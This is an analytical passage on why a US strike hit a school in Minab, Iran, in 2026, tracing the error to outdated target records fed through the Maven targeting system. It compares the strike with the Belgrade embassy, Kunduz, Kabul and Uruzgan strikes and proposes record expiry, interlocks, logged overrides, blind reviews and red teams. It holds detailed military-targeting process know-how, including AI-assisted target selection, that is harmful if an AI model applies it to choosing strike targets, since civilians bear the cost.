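The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database, and the target record still described the building as an IRGC facility.

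In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise each one. Hundreds of new locations had been added to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. Staff fed the school's record into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose and coordinate targets. The school was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

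Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February, while pupils were in class. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles and Just Security reports three. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the number of missiles and the complete list of the dead are still unknown.

The published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 dead in two American strikes that day, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Subtracting the 22 people killed at a sports complex in Lamerd also leaves 156. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* and CBS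 News' *U.N.-backed experts allege U.S. war crimes in Iran* report higher figures.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in KSL | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian health officials and state media, in CBS News | About 170 | Most |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
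| UN mission, in The National | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Some of the gap may come from a mix-up over the figure 168, which state media give as the number of children and the editor's introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) gives as the total. Outside investigators have also had trouble reaching witnesses. Amnesty International could not speak directly to victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

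### Who says what about the cause

The United States government has said little on the record. In response to the UN report in September 2026, the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing and it had nothing to announce. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might be responsible, and said in late June, "I don't think it was us." The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had supplied the target data, referred questions to the Pentagon. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school lay on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. By late September the Pentagon had not released its report, though officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

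Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) and *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally traced the strike to American forces and old data. In the KSL article, CNN's sources said that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information.

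In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence behind some Iranian targets was years old and needed re-vetting, but had approved the targets anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Analysts had not updated every record before the war, and had started with mobile and higher-threat sites. The sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. It is unclear from the reports whether the school's record carried an alert.

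Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times describe a different weakness, which is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, because staff who could see the alerts would not have needed Maven to produce them. The alerts may have stayed in the target-development platform and not appeared in Maven, or senior commanders may have seen them and waived them on behalf of people further down the line. The Pentagon's report should establish which occurred, because the first problem calls for a change to the software and the second for a limit on what a commander may waive.

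Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the school's wrong classification came from a DIA record made years earlier, and officials have said the error is unlikely to have originated with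 AI. The evidence so far suggests that Maven passed on a human mistake faster than people could check it.

The UN mission is the only official body to have published findings. It interviewed 73 people for its wider report on Iran, studied satellite imagery and video, and applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission found the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that American forces had knowingly run a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and that this made the strike a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that the Americans relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Other accounts of the UN report do not mention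 this intelligence, which would imply a different error from a stale record.

Just Security argued earlier that a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. If later reports of bypassed warnings are right, commanders knew that some of their information was unreliable, which makes recklessness easier to argue.

### The embassy in Belgrade

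On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. CIA Director George Tenet told Congress that July that the agency had proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement directorate and had the right street address. To turn the address into coordinates, an officer estimated the building's position from the numbering on parallel streets, using a land-navigation method that was never meant for aiming bombs. The estimated position was that of the embassy, a few hundred metres from the real headquarters.

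Reviewers then searched several databases for protected sites at the location. They found none because the embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996 and no database had its new location. The satellite image showed what looked like an ordinary office building, with no visible flag. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and telephoned colleagues about it, but nobody who heard the concern stopped the mission. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation.

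Just Security, like American officials at the time, cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a case of reliance on an outdated map. A current map might have saved the embassy, because somebody would have seen its name. But the method used to find the coordinates would still have been unsound, and another strike planned that way might have hit an unmarked apartment block.

Within days, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced that the State Department would tell the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The Pentagon would also set up procedures for quickly updating critical no-strike entries. The CIA and the Pentagon would tighten their checks on targets and give more priority to keeping databases current.

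The first of these was the most promising because it required a specific office to report a specific event. Embassies are few, and host governments publish their addresses. Schools and clinics are far more numerous, and no American office is notified when one opens in a hostile country. The promise to keep databases current was not tied to any such event and depended on continued staffing. Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was stretched thin.

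In Belgrade, planners aimed at the wrong place, while in Minab they hit the place they intended but were wrong about what it was used for. Better measurement of coordinates would have helped only in Belgrade. In both cases someone had noticed a problem, but a telephone call or a note in a separate system was not enough to delay the strike.

### Expiry dates and fresh evidence

An expiry date makes a record unusable after a set time unless someone renews it. The right interval depends on how quickly sites change. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings in a target database change use each year. If a record's evidence is t years old, the chance that it still gives the right use is 0.99 to the power of t. Among 1,000 records with ten-year-old evidence, about 96 would be wrong. If no evidence were more than a year old, at most about 10 would be wrong. To bring the risk for each record below one in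 1,000, its evidence would have to be less than about five weeks old.

The 1 percent figure is invented, and many of the changed buildings would be warehouses or empty shells with nobody inside. Still, the arithmetic suggests two limits on how long a record can go without review, perhaps a year for the whole database and much less for any record that enters a strike list. The intelligence on the Tabqa bakery would have exceeded at least the shorter limit.

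The age of a target record has to be measured from the date of the evidence. A typical record has several dates, including when a satellite took the image, when an analyst last judged what the building was for, and when somebody last edited the entry. If age is measured from the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake makes old intelligence look new. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defense secretary refers to the Minab school's place on lists of "verified targets", a label that is worth very little without a date.

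Renewing a record means revalidation, or checking it against current evidence. An analyst could do it in roughly this order:

1. Find the image or report that supports the current classification and note its date.
2. Get a recent image and compare the two, looking for new fences, entrances, markings or signs of children.
3. Search public sources, such as maps, websites and social media, for the address.
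4. Look for positive evidence that the building still has a military use. If there is none, suspend the record.

The fourth step matters most because it makes suspension the default when the image is ambiguous. An analyst who asks only whether anything has changed will tend to renew the file in that case. The step also has to apply to each building separately. The naval base at Minab was still active in 2026, so someone who reviewed the compound as a whole could truthfully have confirmed it as military. Cooper's testimony that the school lay on an active base has the same flaw, because being next to a base does not make a school a military target.

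Recent imagery would probably have been enough at Minab. According to the UN mission, public reporting indicates that satellite images taken before the strike showed figures recognisable as children in the courtyard. But imagery often misses what analysts need to know. The Belgrade embassy looked like any other office, a school looks deserted at night or in the holidays, and a family sheltering in a cellar won't appear. Analysts need images from different hours and days, and public records to explain what they see.

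### The cost of checking thousands of records

Planners may not have time to revalidate targets in the last days before a war. If each check takes half an hour, 50 analysts working ten-hour shifts can check 1,000 targets in one day. If each check takes four hours, they need eight days. These times are guesses, but they show how a force can run out of time to check its targets before a fixed attack date.

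The same work is manageable when it is spread over a year. Reviewing a country's 5,000 recorded sites once a year, at four hours per site, would take 20,000 hours, or the work of about a dozen full-time analysts. That is a small expense for a military that flies more than 1,000 strikes in a day. But the reviews are easy to cut in peacetime, because the resulting errors go unnoticed until the database is needed.

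A force that has fallen behind on checking its target records must decide which to check first. Analysts before the Iran war reportedly began with mobile and higher-threat targets. This made military sense because a missile launcher's old location is useless once it moves, and missing the launcher could get people killed. But fixed sites can also change while they wait to be checked. Those in towns deserve an early check because many people may be inside them, and because checking takes little effort when the imagery already exists.

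Planners can also postpone the targets they haven't checked, since a building will still be there on the third day of a campaign. The planners of the Iran campaign wanted to strike quickly to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a strong reason to hit a missile battery immediately, but a weak one for hitting a single building at the edge of a naval compound, especially a building that nobody had seen the IRGC use for a decade. Just Security, in discussing the legal duty to take feasible precautions, stresses that the school was a fixed site whose conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

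### Connecting doubts to the record

The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab did the hardest part of the job seven years early. With a single linked record, the analyst's remark would have appeared in every program that used the site's identification number and changed the record's status to "disputed". Planners could still have seen the target, but they could not have added it to a strike list until a named analyst had settled the doubt and written down why.

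Keeping target records correct is difficult partly because intelligence agencies restrict some sources to small groups, so the person who sees the evidence may not be allowed to share it with the people who select targets. The record can show that a doubt exists without revealing its source, but planners may then dismiss a warning they cannot evaluate. One building may have two identification numbers, and a remark filed under one will not appear under the other. If anyone can put a target on hold with a vague comment, the database will fill with doubts that nobody has time to resolve. A sensible rule would require the analyst to state what has changed and attach the image that shows it.

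### Searching for protected sites, and errors in the no-strike list

Every time someone adds a target or changes its coordinates, software can search a circle around the aim point for protected sites recorded in the no-strike list, public maps, school and hospital registers, and lists of embassies. It should search by location rather than name, because spellings vary. English-language reports spell the Minab school's name as Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyebeh and Shajareh Tayyiba, and a program looking for one spelling could miss the others.

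The 2015 strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz shows the value of checking targets against the no-strike list automatically. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that the gunship's crew had sent its headquarters the building's coordinates about a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody realised that the locations matched. A computer can make that comparison in well under a second.

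The no-strike list can itself be wrong. It may omit a site or have it at an old address, as with the embassy. Staff may remove a site that still has civilians in it, as they did with the hospital in Mosul. The list can also protect a building for too long, for example when fighters have taken over an abandoned clinic, and so contribute to a missed engagement. No-strike entries therefore need evidence dates and reviews too. The force should lose permission to strike when a target record expires, but an expired no-strike entry should keep protecting the site until someone has checked it, so that a backlog of reviews does not expose a hospital to attack.

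Lawfare points out that failing to keep no-strike lists updated could itself violate the law of war. The published accounts don't establish whether the Minab school was on such a list.

Public data also contain errors. Volunteers edit some online maps, and an army could label its barracks a school. When a target matches a protected site, the software should therefore hold it for review, without clearing or cancelling it automatically. Near a base in a city, the software may also find a match for almost every target. Amnesty has urged the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military installations where feasible. That would reduce the number of matches, but attackers would still have to check for protected sites.

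### Warnings and interlocks

If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon already had software that flagged old intelligence, but a hurried commander could ignore the warning. An interlock is a control that prevents an action until a condition is met. In a targeting system, it would withhold a target's coordinates from the strike list if the evidence for it was too old, an analyst's doubt was still open or the search had found a protected site. It would release them when an analyst attached recent evidence and recorded a decision, or when an authorised officer overrode the block.

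Warnings based on a record's age tend to be poor because so many records are old. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 records trigger an age alert, and that 10 of those 500 describe buildings now in civilian use. Then only one alert in 50 points to a real danger. As with the cargo scanner's alarms, people stop reading these alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. A narrower alert could go off when a new fence appears or a public map shows a school. If it went off 40 times and caught eight of the ten buildings, one alert in five would point to a real danger, though it would miss the other two buildings.

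There is little public evidence on interlocks in targeting software, so the nearest comparison comes from hospitals. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia of a computer alert that made it almost impossible for doctors to prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together. Doctors who received the alert gave up the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. In a related trial, they found that an alert that only required doctors to respond worked no better than a passive message.

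The comparison has limits, since a doctor treats one patient at a time and can often telephone a pharmacist. But it suggests that a block changes behaviour far more than a notice does, and that it will sometimes stop a necessary action. That risk is usually acceptable for a planned strike list, because the force can choose another target, but it may not be when a missile launcher is about to fire. An interlock on old records should therefore cover preselected fixed sites and shouldn't prevent a crew from responding to an attack already under way.

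People under pressure will also look for ways around an interlock. They may copy coordinates by hand into another program, so the interlock has to be at the last point that every planned target passes through. They may also renew hundreds of records without looking at the images. Supervisors can catch this by repeating the checks on a random sample of renewals, starting with those that took only a few seconds.

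### Overrides with a name on them

Some overrides will be justified, so the system has to allow them, and it should record who approved each one, when, which block was overridden and why the target could not wait. Each record should need its own approval. If a commander can waive every age alert with one order, the interlock works only as a warning. At one minute per record, waiving 500 blocks would take more than eight hours, so a commander might postpone the weaker targets instead.

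The approver should have enough rank to defer the target, and preferably should not be the officer responsible for delivering the list on time. A weekly count of overrides also helps the people who maintain the database. If officers override one kind of block nearly every time and later checks find nothing wrong, the rule is probably too strict. Overrides that cluster in one region show that the records there need work.

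A proper log would also have shortened the argument over Minab. CNN's sources blame "senior commanders" without naming any, and the public still cannot tell which records carried warnings or who set those warnings aside. Investigators could have answered both questions from the log on the first day.

These measures might not have saved the school, because a commander under orders to produce 1,000 targets might have signed the override along with many others. But the commander would first have had to read that the evidence for this building was more than ten years old, and perhaps that an analyst had reported changes there in 2019. Those details give a far more specific reason to hesitate than a general warning about an ageing database.

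### What Palantir added to Maven afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said the functions check for factors that would disqualify a target, flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many records the software has examined, how often its flags are wrong, or how many bad records it misses. It is also not public whether a flag blocks the target or only warns the user.

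The software's usefulness will depend heavily on what it can read. If it compares only the documents already in a target's file, it may find contradictions between them, but it cannot find a school that none of them mentions. At Minab, the contradicting note was in another system, and the best evidence was in satellite images and on the school's website. The software needs access to all of these.

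The new functions could also strengthen the assumption that misled staff before the strike, which was that Maven checked for stale data. Staff now have a better reason to believe this, and automation bias could lead them to treat a record without flags as verified. The Pentagon should state in writing which checks the software performs and which its own analysts still have to do. Each target could then show the date of its newest evidence beside the result of the software's review, so that a planner can see when Maven has found no problems in a ten-year-old file.

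## Independent checks of the intelligence

Up-to-date records help much more with fixed targets such as buildings than with a man loading a car, because staff must interpret video, intercepted calls and informants' reports about him as they come in. The usual safeguard against a misreading is a second opinion, but its value depends on whether the second person could have avoided the first one's mistake.

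### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it would fail for different reasons than the judgment it tests. That normally requires different data and different people, who don't know the first conclusion and have the power to stop the strike.

A check works best when it uses a different type of intelligence, because each type has its own weaknesses. Aerial video cannot show the inside of a building or why somebody made a journey. An intercepted call shows at best what the caller believes, and an informant may be lying. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and the law of war, Voss (2025) describes how one type can correct another. If a blurry image might show a radar, staff can ask whether any sensor has picked up military radar signals from the same coordinates. If the signals are detected first, staff can order an image,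 which may show a large apartment block next door.

A reviewer who is new to the case helps because people find it hard to abandon a case they have spent six hours building. But a reviewer who is told to "confirm that they're loading explosives" will look for explosives, so the reviewer should give an opinion before learning what the first team thinks. The reviewer also needs the right to hold the strike until the commander has answered any objection. In Belgrade, an intelligence officer telephoned colleagues with doubts that proved correct, but the strike went ahead anyway.

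### What a second flag adds

In the earlier air-defence example, a check with a 95 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate flagged 190 hostile tracks and 490 harmless ones, so only about 28 percent of its flags were correct.

Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent of the first's. Of the tracks the first check flagged, the second also flags an average of 180.5 of the 190 hostile ones (95 percent) and 24.5 of the 490 non-hostile ones (5 percent). On average, then, 205 tracks are flagged twice, and 88 percent of them are hostile.

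Now suppose that the second check copies the first check's result half the time. Of the tracks that the first check flagged, the second would also flag 97.5 percent of the hostile ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 52.5 percent of the harmless ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05). About 185 hostile and 257 harmless tracks would then have two flags, so a track with two flags would have only a 42 percent chance of being hostile.

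| How often the second check copies the first | Hostile tracks flagged twice | Harmless tracks flagged twice | Chance that a twice-flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 180.5 | 24.5 | 88% |
| One time in ten | 181.5 | 71 | 72% |
| Half the time | 185 | 257 | 42% |
| Always | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Even a little copying makes a second check much less informative. A second flag from an independent check multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 19 (95 divided by 5), while one from a check that copies half the time multiplies them by less than 2. The commander sees two flags in both cases and cannot tell from the screen whether the second check was independent.

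Copying also removes objections. An independent reviewer clears about 466 of the 490 harmless tracks, while one who copies half the time clears about 233. The copying reviewer disagrees only when judging independently, so those objections are just as reliable as the independent reviewer's. A commander should therefore take very seriously a rare objection from a reviewer who usually agrees.

Two analysts who rely on the same informant, map or camera tend to make mistakes together, even if neither copies the other. Engineers call these correlated errors. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies believed that the country had mobile biological-weapons laboratories, largely because of nearly 100 reports from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Because the reports all came from him, they did not corroborate one another. Two reviewers who start from the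 same software recommendation have a similar problem.

The practical remedy is to trace each piece of supporting evidence to its origin and count the separate origins. Even agencies that hide their sources from one another can usually say whether two reports come from the same source.

### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where the United States was evacuating people before its final withdrawal. Intelligence suggested that the group would soon attack again. General Kenneth McKenzie later said that in 36 hours commanders had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted with what the drones were showing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla was among the most frequent details in the reports.

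On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla pulled up at 8:52. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Drones followed the car for eight hours, and at 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children.

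*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) is the most detailed public account of the strike. The New York Times article is based on 66 pages of Central Command's investigation, which the newspaper obtained by suing. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds details about Ahmadi's day. Together, the two articles show how the analysts interpreted one ordinary act after another as part of the plot.

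| What the analysts saw | How they read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stopped at the suspected compound | The attackers' car had arrived | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home, in one of Afghanistan's commonest cars |
| A man handed over a bag | It resembled the computer bag used in the airport bombing | The bag held the laptop |
| The car made many stops on an "erratic route" | The driver was avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K told its members to do | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
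| Men loaded containers with care | The containers held explosives | They held water, because the supply at Ahmadi's home was unreliable |
| Someone shut the gate and a man approached the car | An accomplice was at the staging point | Ahmadi had come home, and the man was his cousin |
| A large fireball followed the missile | The car had been full of explosives | A propane tank had probably ignited |

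The people watching made these interpretations themselves rather than following a software recommendation. Hardly any of the acts could distinguish a bomber from an aid worker, since either would shut a gate and handle a heavy load carefully.

Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose there was initially a 5 percent chance that the car belonged to the plot, and that each of the first five acts in the table had a 90 percent chance of occurring if the driver was a bomber and an 80 percent chance if he was an aid worker. Each act then multiplies the odds of a bomber by 1.125, and all five together raise the probability to about 9 percent. If the watchers overrate each act, treating it as three times more likely for a bomber, the same evidence leaves them 93 percent sure.

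The clues were also correlated, because the same team interpreted each one in light of the earlier ones. If the first stop had not made Ahmadi a suspect, his water containers would have meant nothing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably been sound, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought the mistake was connecting it to that particular house and car.

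Accounts of the compound still differ. McKenzie said it definitely had ties to ISIS-K and that rockets were launched from it the next day. Khan reports that the rockets came from about 200 metres away and that the supposed safe house was the home of Ahmadi's boss. Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. According to The Intercept (2021), Said acknowledged that the military never had the Corolla it should have been looking for under surveillance. McKenzie also said his forces lacked the resources to track anyone else as closely as Ahmadi. The false lead therefore used up surveillance that might have found the real attackers, and better checks could have reduced the risk of missing them as well as the risk of striking the wrong target.

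Some information pointed the other way. Ahmadi spent part of the day at his employer's office, but the strike cell, the team in Qatar that directed the operation, apparently did not know that the building housed an American aid group. Shortly before the strike, new intelligence suggested that the expected attack would not come until the next day. According to one interviewee in Khan's documents, the team went ahead because it feared losing track of the car.

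### What the inspector general found

Said interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved. The one-page public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. (CIVCAS means civilian casualties.) Said found no violation of the law of war and accepted that those involved had believed the car was an imminent threat.

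McKenzie had insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but Said concluded that the compressed timetable made careful analysis difficult. Both were partly right, since the team had eight hours to question its theory about the car but only two minutes to study the courtyard where it stopped.

There were children in the courtyard. Said confirmed that someone studying the recording carefully could see a child two minutes before the launch, but he thought that viewers at the time could easily have missed it. A CIA drone was also following the car, and the agency's analysts reportedly saw children before the missile hit. The analysts sat apart from the strike cell, and their warning did not arrive in time. The teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat.

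Said recommended adopting procedures against confirmation bias, sharing information more widely during an operation, and reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike. The first recommendation would put someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. In Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said imagines that person pointing out that the activity on the screen could be sinister but "could also be very benign". According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said also saw wider sharing as a cross-check, since people outside the cell might notice what those inside had missed.

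An official familiar with the review told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike. That seems plausible for general doubts about the car, which the team could have explained away as it did everything else. It seems less plausible for a clear report of a child beside the car, which would have contradicted the belief that the courtyard was free of civilians. The choice of moment and weapon depended on that belief.

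Said limited the recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in towns. Just Security objects that the methods for identifying targets had developed over many years and that their flaws would not be confined to one tense week. The objection is strong because analysts preparing a planned strike have more time, but they can spend it collecting more weak clues that fit what they already suspect.

### The lost warning at Uruzgan

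At Uruzgan in 2010, an independent team of image analysts in Florida was watching the same video as the drone crew in Nevada. The analysts raised the right doubt when they reported at least one child near the vehicles. In the transcript quoted by Holder (2021) in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, the crew responded with disbelief and swearing, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to see children but slow to see rifles.

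About two hours later, the pilot told the ground controller that the analysts saw "two possible children". The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers, and within two minutes everyone on the line had settled on "adolescents". The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Only this much weaker version of the analysts' warning reached the controller, who was beside the ground commander.

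The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), says that the drone crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The analysts worked in a different place from the crew, but they needed their own line to the commander because their reports went through the crew, whose theory they contradicted.

The crew had also made its theory almost impossible to disprove. When the men on the screen did not appear to be carrying weapons, the pilot suggested that they were hiding them under their clothes. An outsider could have asked what the crew would expect to see if the men were ordinary travellers. The answer, men with no visible weapons, matched what was on the screen.

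### Red teams

A red team is a person or group assigned to argue against the prevailing reading of the evidence. In a strike cell, the job could work like this:

1. The critic writes down at least one innocent explanation for the target's behaviour before the team becomes committed.
2. For each new observation, the critic asks how likely it would be under that explanation.
3. The critic names something that would tell the two explanations apart, such as who owns a building the car has visited, and asks someone to look it up.
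4. Before the strike, the critic states the best remaining objection and the commander answers it on the record.

Experiments suggest that sincere dissent improves a group's thinking more than assigned dissent does. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had groups of employees and managers discuss a business decision. Groups whose members already agreed preferred to read material that supported their choice. Real disagreement within the group reduced this preference more than a devil's advocate assigned to argue the other side did. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, likewise found that a sincere dissenter prompted better thinking than someone assigned to dissent.

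These discussions took place in quiet rooms, and the participants did not fear that a bomb would go off if they hesitated. The result still makes sense, because colleagues can discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make one, and they soon ignore a critic who objects to every strike. A force can partly avoid this by choosing critics from outside the unit, changing them often and giving them their own data. Someone who knows the neighbourhood and can identify the building as an aid office has a real reason to object.

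### Blind second reviews

In a blind review, the second person answers before hearing the first person's answer. The best evidence for this practice comes from other professions. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Only one examiner repeated the original verdict, while three said that the prints did not match and one could not decide. The sample is tiny, but the examiners were judging the same prints as before, with a different story attached.

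Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015) tested blind review on a much larger scale, in a Dutch breast-cancer screening programme where two radiologists read each scan. Every other month, the second radiologist could not see the first one's decision. Over more than 87,000 scans, the programme caught 83 percent of cancers with blind reading and 76 percent without it. Blind reading also produced slightly more false alarms, at 2.6 percent of scans compared with 2.2 percent.

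The women in the study went for further tests if either radiologist was concerned. A similar rule in targeting would hold a strike if either reviewer objected. This would prevent some mistaken strikes and delay some justified ones, and blinding would probably increase both effects.

Ideally, a blind reviewer would have received clips of the car being loaded before the Kabul strike, along with a neutral question, such as what the containers might hold. The reviewer would not have heard about ISIS-K or a white Corolla. Some of that withheld context is relevant, however, including the fact that a recent bomber had used a computer bag. Forensic scientists deal with this by having examiners record a first judgment, then revealing the context and recording any change. If the reviewer changes the answer from "probably water" to "explosives" only after hearing the theory, the commander learns that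 the judgment rests mostly on the theory rather than the video.

### Weighing competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also train analysts in structured methods that force them to consider alternatives. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most evidence for it. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

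In Kabul, the method would have removed most of the observations in the table above, because shutting a gate, carrying a bag and loading containers all fit both a bomber and an aid worker. It would have left the link between the car and the compound and the visit to an office that nobody had identified, so the obvious next step would have been to identify the office.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues gave professionals a complicated case to solve (*Confirmation bias in complex analyses*, 2008). The method reduced confirmation bias in those who had never worked in intelligence analysis, but not significantly in those who had. Participants mostly agreed about which explanation each item of evidence supported. Their bias was in how much weight they gave the evidence, which marking a table does little to correct.

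In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a related paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report that the untrained group was slightly more accurate.

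These studies were small and used written problems rather than live video. Listing alternatives may still help, but the studies show that a completed table is poor evidence that an analyst has overcome a bias, so commanders should not accept one in place of a second source.

The 2018 paper found a much better remedy. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61 percent. Averaging works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it too depends on independence. If n analysts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging shrinks the variance of the error to this fraction of one analyst's:

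r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging the estimates of ten analysts whose errors are independent reduces the error variance to 10 percent of a single analyst's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55 percent, and adding more analysts can't bring it below 50 percent. A strike cell that wants to use averaging should therefore collect private estimates before anybody speaks. Three people can each write down a percentage in less than a minute, and if their answers range from 20 to 90, the commander learns that the video is far more ambiguous than the conversation suggests.

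### Civilian-harm teams

A civilian-harm team maps civilian life around a target, while most targeting staff study the enemy. The team also proposes less harmful options, such as striking at another hour, using a smaller weapon or choosing a different aim point. It uses sources that a strike cell rarely consults, including aid groups, school timetables, utility maps and people who have lived in the area. In Kabul, such a team could have pointed out that people ordinarily carried full jugs because water was short. It might also have known the aid group's address. Just Security found it remarkable that the military did not have that address after 20 years in the city.

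The Kabul strike and the earlier one at Baghuz led Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to order a plan for preventing civilian deaths, according to PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Pentagon published in August 2022, provided for specialist staff at the commands that run operations and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them. It also called for measures against cognitive bias and mistaken identification, including red teams. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 3000.17, which turned much of the plan into standing policy.

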